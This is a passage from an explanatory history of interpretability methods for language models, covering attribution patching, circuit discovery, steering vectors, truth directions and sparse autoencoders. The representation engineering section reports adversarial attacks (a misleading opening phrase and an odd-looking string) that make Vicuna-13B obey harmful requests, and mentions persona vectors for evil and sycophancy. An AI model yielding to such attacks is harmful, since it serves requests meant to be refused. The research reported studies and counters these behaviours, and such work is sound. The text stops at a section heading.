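The estimate fails where F is curved, as in the saturation example from the work on saliency maps. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − a) rises to 1 at a = 1 and then stays constant. Replacing a = 2 with a′ = 0 lowers the output by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. Patching from 0 to 2 starts where the gradient is 1, so the estimated effect is 2, although the true effect is 1.

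In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied the estimate to connections as well as components, a method called edge attribution patching (EAP). They used it to find circuits, the subsets of components and connections that carry out a task. On a small model that completes Python documentation, the estimates matched real patching poorly (R² = 0.27) and were on average about twice the size of the real effects. Yet over three tasks, EAP was better than a slower method based on real patching at recovering circuits that people had found by hand.

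They also found that every estimate is zero when the metric is KL divergence, which measures how far a patched model's predictions are from the original ones. The divergence is zero before any patch and can never be negative, so the unpatched model is at a minimum, where the gradient is zero.

Hanna and colleagues noticed that EAP's formula is essentially the same as gradient times input with a baseline, which Shrikumar and colleagues had published for input features in 2017. Kramár and colleagues found the same approximation in research from 2016 and 2017 on pruning, the removal of unneeded parts of a network. Nanda named integrated gradients as a favourite method but knew of no work that used it to approximate patching. Syed and colleagues cite no saliency research. Mechanistic researchers therefore inherited the general idea of gradient attribution but rediscovered this formula and its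 trouble with flat gradients.

### Three repairs

Hanna and colleagues borrowed the repair from integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, runs the model on several blends of the two prompts' embeddings and averages the gradients:

score = (a′ − a) · (1/m) Σ_k ∇F at the blend z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)

Here z and z′ are the embeddings of the original and the other prompt, k runs from 1 to m, and m = 5 blends were enough. In the saturation example, if the activation changes linearly with the blend, the average gradient approaches 1/2 as m grows. Multiplying by −2 gives the true effect of −1.

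They tested the method on six tasks in GPT-2 small by replacing everything outside a circuit with activations from the other prompt. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits did not work at all until they contained 1,000 connections, because EAP had missed an essential connection from the input to the first block of neurons, which EAP-IG found. But on indirect object identification, circuits from both methods recovered only about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits from real patching quickly passed 80%.

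Like the baselines of saliency maps, the blends have the drawback of resembling no real input. Syed and colleagues found that their worst estimates involved connections from the embeddings and suspected that averages of two embeddings made the model behave abnormally.

Kramár and colleagues dealt with saturation differently. Their method, AtP\*, calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the rest of the network. Suppose one of two tokens has an attention score 8 higher than the other's, giving it a weight of 0.9997, and a patch would make the scores equal and reduce the weight to 0.5. The softmax is nearly flat at the starting point, so the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.003. The exact calculation adds less compute than two forward passes for all the queries and keys together.

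AtP\* also addresses cancellation between direct and indirect effects. If a component's direct effect is 1 and its indirect effect through later layers is −0.9, the total is 0.1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 11% brings the estimated total close to zero. Kramár and colleagues therefore block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Neither repair comes from saliency research, which their paper does not cite.

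The third repair, relevance patching (RelP; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), replaces the gradient with the coefficients of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The LRP rules it uses treat parts of the network as constants during the backward pass, including attention weights and the factors that normalise each vector. Many models use the activation function x · σ(x), where σ(x) lies between 0 and 1. At x = −1.28 the output is −0.28 and the slope is zero, so a gradient-based estimate of the effect of changing x to 0 is zero. RelP holds σ(x) at 0.218 and gives the correct estimate, 1.28 × 0.218 = 0.28. The estimate is exact only when the replacement value is zero.

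On 100 prompts for indirect object identification, estimated patching effects for GPT-2 Large's blocks of neurons had a correlation with the real effects of 0.006 using attribution patching and 0.956 using RelP. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. The RelP paper's authors included Nanda and Oliver Eberle, who had co-written earlier work on LRP for transformers, so mechanistic interpretability inherited this repair through people as well as citations. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) developed the same method at about the same time in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

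LRP had violated one of the axioms for saliency maps and scored poorly on the randomisation test. With activation patching, researchers had better evidence for LRP because they could compare each estimate with the actual effect of the patch.

### Benchmark results

Mueller and colleagues compared methods by building circuits of many sizes and calculating

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

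where m is the difference between two answers' logits and "nothing" means that every component has been ablated. A perfect circuit has f = 1. The table shows the average distance of f from 1, so lower numbers are better. Qwen-2.5 is a model with half a billion parameters, and the last column covers simple multiple-choice questions.

| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect objects | Qwen-2.5, indirect objects | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
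|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Real patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| EAP, optimal ablation | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| EAP, activations from another prompt | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, activations from another prompt | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

EAP-IG did best on average across the benchmark. Arora and colleagues later reported that RelP beat the other attribution methods on the same benchmark, using one backward pass instead of several. Replacing activations with those from another prompt worked better than replacing them with either constant, but the benchmark also scored the circuits using activations from another prompt, which gave that method an advantage.

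Activation patching itself did badly on Qwen-2.5, even though it is the method that EAP approximates. Mueller and colleagues had used fewer examples for it because it was slow. They also point out that it tests each connection separately, so its results may not predict the effect of removing many connections together.

The lesson about flat gradients is now standard. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) and *Beyond Patching* (2026) both describe saturation as a known weakness of EAP and credit Sundararajan and colleagues with the remedy.

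The attribution graphs that Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025 also rely on gradients. The method replaces the model's blocks of neurons with transcoders, networks trained to reproduce the blocks' outputs using a small number of active features. For each prompt, it then freezes the attention weights and normalisation factors, much as RelP does. This makes the path from one feature to the input of the next linear, so activation times gradient gives the direct effect without any error from curvature.

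That accuracy applies to the stand-in, which may differ from the original model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested the features of transcoders and sparse autoencoders, a similar kind of stand-in, on five model families. They replaced one word of a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. The number of features in both sets, divided by the number in either set, averaged between 0.37 and 0.79. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the average fell to between 0.13 and 0.54.

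Some of this instability comes from the models themselves. GPT-2 predicted a different next token after 21% of the single-word changes. Ghorbani and colleagues had similarly attributed the fragility of saliency maps to the network rather than to the maps.

### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Meng and colleagues chose which layers to edit by assuming that if restoring a layer's activation brings back "Paris", that layer probably stores the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They measured how strongly tracing pointed to a layer for a given fact, then edited that layer and checked whether the model had adopted the new fact. The strength of the tracing result was almost unrelated to whether the edit succeeded. The choice of layer predicted success much better, and adding the tracing result barely improved the prediction.

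Restoring an activation shows that it carries enough information to recover the old answer, whereas an edit has to produce a new answer and can do so at any layer the information passes through. If layer 5 writes "Paris" into a token's vector and the next layers leave it there, an edit at layer 15 can subtract "Paris" and add "Rome", even though layer 15 never stored the fact. Nanda gives a related warning that, in indirect object identification, patching tracks how information about the repeated name moves through the model but does not show what the model computes from it.

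This finding was new because saliency maps locate evidence in the input, so nobody could have used them to choose which weights to edit. The most similar result is the lesson from concept activation vectors that the best direction for detecting a concept may be the wrong one for changing it. Been Kim, who led the work on those vectors, co-authored the editing study with Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal, who had earlier shown how unfamiliar replacements distort explanations of text classifiers.

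### The subspace illusion

Researchers can also patch a single direction in a layer, leaving the rest of its activations unchanged. Makelov, Lange and Nanda warned in 2023 that such a patch can change the output through a route the model does not normally use.

Suppose a layer has two activations, p and q. Activation p is 1 when a concept is present and 0 when it is absent, but nothing later in the network uses it. The output equals q, which is 0 on every real input. Patching p from an input with the concept into one without it does not change the output. Patching q does not change it either, because q is 0 in both runs.

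Now suppose a researcher patches the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The source activations are (1, 0), and their component along v is 1/√2. The base activations are (0, 0), with a component of 0. The patch adds the difference along v:

(0, 0) + (1/√2) · (1, 1)/√2 = (0.5, 0.5)

Here p detects the concept and q controls the output, but no real input connects them. The patch raises the output from 0 to 0.5 by pushing q to a value that never occurs naturally. This makes the direction v seem both to represent the concept and to control the output, and a search for the direction with the largest effect may well find it.

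Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because it covered explanations that most people would accept. They attributed the illusions found in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the directions. The example shows that the illusion can happen, but not how often. Researchers can guard against it by checking whether the patched activations resemble those of real inputs. As with older removal methods, the problem is that the replacement can produce activations unlike those the model normally has, even though the copied value comes from a real run.

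### When another component is enough

Patching one component at a time can miss components that matter. Suppose two attention heads each detect that "John" appears twice in the prompt. Each head has an activation of 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the model gives the correct answer, "Mary", if at least one of the two activations is 1.

Replacing the first head's activation with 0 in the clean run changes nothing, because the second head is still active. Replacing only the second changes nothing either. A researcher who removed one head at a time would conclude that neither matters, but removing both destroys the answer. Nanda points out that the direction of the patch affects what a researcher can see:

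| The answer needs | Corrupt one head in the clean run | Restore one head in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head | No effect | Full recovery |
| Both heads | Answer lost | No effect |

Running the experiment in both directions therefore distinguishes these two cases, but larger groups of interchangeable components may require many combinations.

A further complication in language models is that some components become active only when others fail. In their 2022 study of indirect object identification, Wang and colleagues found backup heads that took over when they removed the heads that normally copy the name. McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a similar "hydra effect" in 2023, in which a later layer compensated for part of the loss when they ablated an attention layer. This surprised them because the models had been trained without dropout, which forces a model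 to cope with missing parts.

Suppose the output is h₁ + h₂, where the first head's output h₁ is normally 1 and the backup head's output h₂ is 1 − h₁. Ablating the first head changes h₁ to 0 and h₂ to 1, so the output stays at 1 and the total effect is zero. Holding h₂ at its normal value of 0 during the ablation gives a direct effect of −1.

Kramár and colleagues note that activation patching underestimates the importance of such components. Measuring only direct effects does not fully solve this, because it misses components that affect the output only through other components. Mechanistic interpretability inherited the distinction between direct and indirect effects from causal mediation analysis.

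Redundancy was already known in 2016, when Veit and colleagues found that deleting a layer from an image classifier with skip connections often reduces its accuracy only slightly. But they attributed this to the many parallel paths in such networks, which would make a deleted layer dispensable even if no other layer changed its behaviour. The new finding was that a component can change its behaviour in response to the removal of another.

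### More than one correct circuit

The example with two interchangeable heads also raises a question about what counts as the circuit for a task. Researchers usually ask for a small circuit that is faithful, meaning that it preserves the behaviour when they ablate everything else. Many also ask for completeness, which means that the rest of the model cannot perform the task without the circuit. The scores for the example are:

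| Circuit | Performance of the circuit alone | Performance of everything else |
|---|---|---|
| First head | 1 | 1 |
| Second head | 1 | 1 |
| Both heads | 1 | 0 |

Two circuits are both perfectly faithful and as small as possible, but only a third circuit is complete. Hanna and colleagues expect few circuits to be both faithful and complete, but testing completeness takes a lot of computation.

They also found that two circuits can share many components and still behave differently. The circuit for naming a country from its capital and the circuit for naming a category, such as "gems" for diamonds, shared 58% of their combined components. The category circuit scored 0.61 for faithfulness on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task.

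In 2025, Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit in networks small enough to allow it. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, they found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even for random networks. That paper attributes the problem to overdetermination, in which several mechanisms are each sufficient to produce a behaviour. It recommends more varied and targeted interventions, because a stricter statistical test of the same intervention would not separate the candidate explanations.

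The dispute over attention weights had already raised the possibility of several valid explanations, but many mechanistic researchers hoped to find the one algorithm a network uses. New work showed that the results of causal experiments, which were supposed to be stricter than attention maps, can also be consistent with several explanations.

In 2025, Sutter and colleagues found a different weakness, in causal abstraction. To test whether a network follows an algorithm, a researcher needs a map between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. In the addition example, the map was simple because certain neurons stored s. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any invertible function, however complicated, it can match almost any network to almost any algorithm under mild assumptions. In one experiment, their maps achieved a perfect score for indirect object identification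 on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

The map can do the computation that the researcher attributes to the network, just as Hewitt and Liang had found that a large probe can learn a task by itself. Sutter's co-author Tiago Pimentel had published on flexible probes in 2020, so that lesson was inherited, but the proof that it extends to causal interventions was new.

Restricting the map makes a good score more informative, because the test can then fail. Mueller and colleagues used a method that allows only linear maps. On school science questions, they tested a hypothesis about how two models keep track of the correct option, and the models' best layers matched it in 88% and 84% of interventions. For two-digit addition, the variable for the carried digit matched in only 35% and 65%. A low score might mean that the model adds in some other way, or that it stores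 the carried digit in a form that no linear map can find.

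## 2022–2026: Concept directions return as steering vectors

Steering is cruder than activation patching, which copies an activation that the model produced on another input. A researcher finds a direction that seems to represent a concept, such as honesty, and adds it to the activations while the model writes. This direction, called a steering vector, closely resembles a concept activation vector (CAV), which TCAV uses to measure a concept's influence on an image classifier. Both come from contrasting sets of examples and assume that a single direction can represent a concept.

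Saphra and Wiegreffe trace steering vectors to the word vectors of 2013, which could solve analogies by arithmetic ("king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen"). They cite Subramani and colleagues (2022) and Turner and colleagues (2023) as examples of steering papers. Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, who co-wrote the TCAV paper, also worked on *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), which used a difference of means to make a language model more truthful. The idea of a concept direction was therefore at least partly inherited.

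### From examples to behaviour

The simplest way to make a steering vector has five steps:

1. The researcher collects texts that show the concept and texts that do not, keeping them as similar as possible in other ways.
2. The model processes both sets, and the researcher records the activations in one layer, often at the last token.
3. The researcher averages each set and subtracts: v = μ₊ − μ₋.
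4. While the model writes, a program replaces the layer's activations h with h + αv, where α sets the strength.
5. The researcher tries several strengths and checks whether the concept appears in the text and whether the text still makes sense.

Suppose a layer has two units, whose activations are (3, 1) and (5, 3) for two honest answers and (1, 1) and (3, 3) for two dishonest ones. The averages are (4, 2) and (2, 2), so their difference is v = (2, 0). With α = 1.5, the program adds αv = (3, 0), which changes activations of (2, 1) to (5, 1).

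TCAV would use such a direction only to calculate a slope. If F is an output score, then for a small α

F(h + αv) ≈ F(h) + α ∇F(h) · v

and the last term contains TCAV's directional derivative. TCAV therefore predicts the effect of a very small step, whereas steering takes a large one and shows the result. In a language model the effect can also build up, because each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next.

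### Truth directions

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a direction that separates true from false statements in Meta's LLaMA-2 models, using simple statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They patched in activations from the same prompt with "Toronto" instead of "Chicago" and found that activations at the end of the statement strongly affected whether the model labeled it true, so they collected their example activations there.

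They then compared two directions, the weights of a probe trained by logistic regression and the difference of means. To test them, they added each direction to the activations for false statements about the meanings of Spanish words, and subtracted it for true ones. They measured the effect on false statements as

(d_steered − d_false) / (d_true − d_false)

where d is the probability of the answer "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". If d is −0.6 for false statements, 0.4 for true ones and 0.2 for steered false ones, the effect is 0.8. An effect of 1 means that the model accepts false statements as confidently as it normally accepts true ones. The results for the model with 13 billion parameters were:

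| Statements used to find the direction | Probe, false to true | Probe, true to false | Means, false to true | Means, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus negated versions | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| "x is larger than y" | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus "x is smaller than y" | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Likely and unlikely text, not factual | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.54 |

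The two methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but the difference of means was much better at changing the model's answers. The gap was smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, where the probe sometimes did better. For example, with directions from the city statements, the probe scored 0.99 for changing answers from true to false, compared with 0.89 for the difference of means.

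The explanation is the one that Haufe and colleagues had given for brain recordings. A classifier's weights partly serve to cancel unrelated variation, so they differ from the change that the concept itself produces. Marks and Tegmark proved that, with unlimited data and the same spread around both averages, logistic regression finds the direction

w = Σ⁻¹v

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations around their averages. Multiplying w by Σ therefore gives v again. Apart from scaling, this is the correction that Haufe and colleagues had already published.

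Marks and Tegmark cite neither that paper nor TCAV and share no author with either, so they rediscovered the lesson. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later made the connection in *Steering LLMs?*, where they cite Haufe and colleagues when choosing which of a sparse autoencoder's two sets of weights to treat as concept directions.

The last row of the table shows that steering alone cannot establish that a vector represents truth. The direction in that row came from text that stated no facts and differed only in how probable its final token was, yet it steered the smaller model almost as well as some of the truth directions. In the Spanish statements, truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95, so making a statement seem more probable may be enough to make the model call it true. Other evidence does distinguish the two, because probes trained on the probable and improbable text did worse than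 chance on some datasets where true statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Japan", tend to be improbable.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) used a toy model to show how such a direction might form. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, they trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false. In such data, knowing whether a text has been accurate so far helps to predict what comes next. The network first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true statements from false ones.

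### Representation engineering and Belinkov's objection

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) applied directions to many more concepts, including honesty, harmfulness, emotion and bias. They presented this as a top-down alternative to mechanistic interpretability, one that starts from patterns across many neurons and leaves out the circuits that produce them.

Their basic method asks the model about a concept, for instance with a prompt that ends "The amount of honesty is", and records the activations at the last token. It then subtracts the activations of one text from those of another and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. This takes between 5 and 128 examples and no labels, except to choose the layer and decide which end of the direction means "honest". Zou and colleagues used the resulting vector v in three ways:

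- adding or subtracting it: h ± v
- strengthening whichever side the activations are already on: h + sign(h · v) v
- removing it: h − (h · v / ‖v‖²) v

Amnesic probing had used the third operation to erase what a probe finds.

One experiment steered the chatbot Vicuna-13B with a harmfulness direction and gave it 500 new instructions, half of them harmful. The experiment also included two attacks designed to stop the model from refusing: a misleading opening phrase and a string of odd-looking text.

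| Steering | Harmless requests followed, no attack | Harmful requests refused, no attack | Refused, opening phrase | Refused, odd text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 99% | 65% | 16% |
| Adding the vector | 86% | 99% | 78% | 81% |
| Strengthening the existing side | 88% | 99% | 84% | 83% |

Even when the model was under attack, the direction distinguished harmful from harmless requests with over 90% accuracy. Without steering, the model still obeyed most of the harmful requests, so once again, being able to read a concept from the activations did not mean that the concept controlled the behaviour. Steering restored most of the refusals but also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

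Results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, show why simple baselines matter. The largest LLaMA-2 chat model chose the right answer 29.9% of the time under the standard scoring. Reading a truthfulness direction raised this to between 65.9% and 69.8%, depending on the examples used, but asking the model how truthful each answer was also raised it, to 59.2%. For the 13-billion-parameter version, asking gave 50.3% and reading the direction gave between 49.6% and 54.2%.

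Yonatan Belinkov criticised this paper in 2023 for ignoring about five years of research, though he also called it important work. The current version cites TCAV, *Network Dissection*, *Net2Vec*, probes and amnesic probing, but Zou and colleagues may have added some of these references after his criticism. If citation is the test, the use of concept directions counts as inherited.

However, Belinkov objected to how little the paper engages with earlier work, and that objection still has force. The paper cites TCAV only in a list of papers that locate concepts in directions, and it discusses probes in one sentence. Its review of earlier work on locating and editing concepts mentions neither control tasks nor causal mediation analysis. The last step of its method fits a linear model to activations, as a probe does, so the criticisms of probes apply to it directly. Zou and colleagues acknowledge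 the most important criticism, warning that a direction that reads a concept well may not control it. A later survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), still describes the approach as different from probing.

By 2025 researchers used the same subtraction for character traits. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic extracted "persona vectors" for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, starting from a written description of each trait. They found that when further training changed a model's personality, its activations shifted along the matching vector. Steering against the trait reduced such changes, and adding the vector during training could prevent them. Monitoring training this way is a new use of concept directions, which TCAV used to explain the decisions of a finished classifier.

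### Random directions and ordinary prompts

Adding any large vector to a network can change its behaviour, so a steering experiment needs a control. TCAV had compared its scores with those from random examples, and amnesic probing had removed random directions. Zou and colleagues ran a similar check when they tried to stop a LLaMA-2 model from reciting famous quotations. Without steering, the model completed 89.3% of them word for word. Subtracting a memorisation direction found with other quotations reduced this to 47.6%, while a vector with the same numbers in shuffled order reduced it only to 85.4%, so most of the effect came from the direction itself. Subtracting the memorisation direction lowered the model's accuracy in dating historical events only from 97.2% to 96.2%.

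Outperforming a random vector is a weak test, though, because a user can also get a model to mention baseball by asking it to. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and finetuning on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. It tested two layers of each model, using 500 concepts per layer. For each concept, the supervised methods learned from 72 ordinary responses and 72 texts that a language model generated to express the concept.

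A method then had to work the concept into the model's answers to unrelated instructions. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

which punishes imbalance. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the total zero. A vector strong enough to make the model repeat "baseball" endlessly therefore earns nothing.

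Prompting steered best, followed by finetuning. Among the methods that act on activations, only ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, came close. It trains one direction both to detect the concept and to steer, so it doesn't rely on a direction found for one purpose also working for the other. The difference of means was among the best methods for detecting concepts, but not for steering. Sparse autoencoders did worse than the difference of means at both tasks, even though the list of concepts came from the labels of the autoencoders' own features.

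Those labels may have been part of the problem. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to concepts using posts that people had tagged by topic on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Steering with the matched sparse autoencoder features worked nearly as well as LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains relatively few parameters, but still worse than prompting. Their procedure kept only the best matches between features and tags, so the result provides little evidence about concepts that have no good feature. They also point out that prompting has an unfair advantage, since developers train these models to follow instructions.

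The benchmark measures how well a method inserts a topic into a cooperative model's answers. It does not test cases where instructions fail, such as the attacks on Vicuna. Steering may be more useful in those cases, but it has to outperform prompting before anyone can claim it is a better way to control models in general.

### Where steering fails to generalise

A steering vector that works on average can still fail on individual inputs. In 2024 Tan and colleagues found that a vector's effect varied greatly between inputs, and that on some inputs it was the opposite of the one intended. Some of this variation came from biases unrelated to the concept, such as a tendency to pick one answer option. Several vectors also stopped working well after reasonable changes to the prompt.

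The truth experiments suggest one cause. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the directions separating true from false were opposite for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, so a vector from either set would push the other the wrong way. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two directions agreed. In one layer of the smaller model, the directions for plain and negated statements about cities were roughly at right angles. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a direction found from plain statements may partly track how closely two words are associated, such as "Beijing" and "China". Negating a statement reverses its truth but doesn't change that association.

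More varied examples should help separate truth from such correlated features, but the table shows that they don't always. Adding the "smaller than" statements made probes more accurate on Spanish words, but the effect of steering false statements with the difference of means fell from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark had no explanation. Testing a vector as a classifier on new topics therefore cannot replace testing how well it steers on them.

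### Language models with built-in concepts

With steering, researchers look for concepts in a model that was not required to learn them. In August 2026, Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs instead trained concepts into Steerling-8B, much as Koh and colleagues had used concept bottlenecks to train them into image classifiers.

They argue that explanations produced after training can succeed but aren't guaranteed to, because training rewards only good predictions. Their examples include the familiar weaknesses of probes, gradients and word deletion. A model's written reasoning may also differ from the computation behind its answer. Even a faithful explanation may apply to only one training run, since two equally accurate models can work differently inside.

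Their alternative constrains training in four ways:

- **Labels:** An automated system labels passages of the training text with more than 33,000 concepts, from broad topics to tone.
- **Architecture:** The model's last step adds up separate contributions from the concepts.
- **Missing words:** The model learns to fill in masked tokens, so removing a word creates a familiar input.
- **Extra penalties:** Training penalises concept values that disagree with the labels, and discourages the model from routing its predictions around the concepts.

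The logit of a possible next token y is

ℓ_y = Σ_c φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

where φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is a remainder that belongs to no concept. Suppose the logit for "goal" is 5, made up of 3 from sports, −0.5 from politics and a remainder of 2.5. Switching off sports must lower it to 2. With an ordinary steering vector, the researcher has to run the model to find out what happens.

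The concept layer makes up 4% of the model's parameters. In experiments with models of many sizes, the constraints reduced performance by a small, fixed amount regardless of size, while the measures of interpretability improved. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That comparison does not separate the effect of the constraints from that of less training, so the experiments across sizes are better evidence that the constraints reduce performance only slightly. Those experiments did not include models as large as the leading ones.

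The exact sum covers only the last step. It does not show how the earlier layers arrived at the value for "sports", and Madsen and colleagues do not claim to explain every neuron. Koh and colleagues' worry about letting information bypass the concepts also applies to the remainder, which might still contain some information about sports after someone switches the concept off. A concept variable can also contain extra information, as in the paper's example of a "sports" variable that contains hidden information about gender. The formula would still correctly predict the effect of changing that variable, but the label "sports" would not describe everything the change removed.

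## 2022–2026: Sparse autoencoders and the comparison with random networks

Someone has to name a concept before building a steering vector or concept bottleneck for it, but sparse autoencoders don't require concepts to be named in advance. They are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few learned directions, each of which should stand for one concept. In 2023, researchers trained them on the activations of small language models and found thousands of directions that seemed interpretable. In 2025, other researchers applied the same method to transformers with random weights, and many of the directions they found also seemed interpretable.

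### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two neurons, but the model needs to keep track of three features: Arabic script, DNA sequences and legal text. It can give each feature its own direction, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

Arabic = (1, 0), DNA = (−0.5, 0.87), legal = (−0.5, −0.87)

On an Arabic text the activations are (1, 0). A later layer can measure each feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction, which gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Replacing negative numbers with zero leaves 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If Arabic and DNA appear together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the same steps give 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so each of the two features seems half as strong as it is. If all three features appear, the activations cancel out to (0, 0).

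This arrangement works only if the features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. According to the superposition hypothesis, real networks pack in features this way on a large scale. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier Anthropic work on toy models, which showed that superposition can arise during training when the useful features are sparse.

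Bricken and colleagues first tried to avoid the problem by training models in which very few neurons are active at a time. The neurons still responded to unrelated things, and a small example shows why. Suppose four contexts, A to D, are equally common, each is followed by a different token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron detects only A, the model predicts perfectly after A and guesses among the other three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the ambiguous neuron. They concluded that they would have to separate the features after training.

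### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder computes how strongly each learned feature is present in an activation vector x, and the decoder adds up the features' directions to rebuild x:

f_i = ReLU(e_i · (x − b) + c_i)

x̂ = b + Σ f_i d_i

Here e_i is the encoder's direction for feature i, d_i is the decoder's, and b and c_i are constants. There are usually many more features than neurons. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise the average of

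‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises using many features, and λ sets how much that matters.

The second term selects the right directions. In the example, the DNA activations are (−0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder that has learned the DNA direction can rebuild them with one feature of strength 1, with a penalty of λ. An autoencoder whose directions point left, right, up and down can also rebuild them exactly, but it needs 0.5 of "left" and 0.87 of "up", which raises the penalty to 1.37λ. Some later versions drop the penalty and limit the number of active features directly. TopK autoencoders, for example, keep only the k largest activations and set the rest to zero.

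The autoencoder does not name the directions it produces. To label a feature, researchers usually have a language model write a one-sentence description based on texts that activate it. They then test whether a language model can use the description to predict where else the feature will be active. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, describes two versions of this test that take little compute. In detection, the model identifies which texts in a mixed set activate the feature. In fuzzing, some words in each text are marked, and the model classifies whether they are the words that activated the feature.

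### Features in a one-layer transformer

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion of its activation vectors, and examined one with 4,096 features most closely.

One feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic. No single neuron matched the feature, and the most similar one responded to a mixture of languages. Some features surprised the researchers, including three that responded to base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. One of these seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it tended to respond to strings that decode to ordinary text.

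The researchers chose these examples because they were easy to check, so they also rated a random selection. One researcher scored features and neurons without knowing which was which, using texts from the whole range of activation, not just the strongest. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater could not guess what a neuron represented. In another test, Claude used descriptions of features and neurons to pick out the tokens that each made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

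Replacing the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction increased the model's loss by 21% as much as setting them to zero did, so Bricken and colleagues say the features recover 79% of what the layer contributes. That figure overstates the recovery, because setting activations to zero is unusually damaging.

They also asked whether the features describe the model or only the text it reads, and ran three checks:

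- The autoencoder never sees how a feature affects the output. If a feature that responds to Arabic also makes Arabic tokens more likely, the model must have made that connection.
- They trained a second transformer from a different random start. For a typical feature in the first model, the most similar feature in the second had a correlation of 0.72 with it. The figure for neurons was 0.46.
- They shuffled the entries of each of the transformer's weight matrices and trained an autoencoder on the result. Many features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary pieces of LaTeX or computer code, and the researchers could not make much sense of them.

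The researchers concluded that training had given the activations a richer structure than the text alone could provide. The third check is the randomisation test from research on saliency maps, although here its result depended on the researchers' own interpretation of the features.

### Sparse coding before language models

Bricken et al. acknowledge that the mathematics was not new. Sparse coding, or dictionary learning, rebuilds data from a few elements of a large dictionary. Olshausen and Field used it in 1996 to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to images. Faruqui et al. and Arora et al. later applied sparse coding to word vectors, and Subramanian et al. did so with a sparse autoencoder. In 2021, Yun, Olshausen and colleagues applied dictionary learning to a 12-layer transformer.

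Sharkey, Braun and Millidge then proposed sparse autoencoders in December 2022 to undo superposition, and Bricken and colleagues credit them with focusing on the method while Anthropic was still considering several. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues worked in parallel with the Anthropic team and published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024). Mechanistic interpretability therefore inherited the technique, but its scale and purpose changed, as researchers now wanted to take apart a network's computation and not just make word vectors readable.

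### Training autoencoders on random transformers

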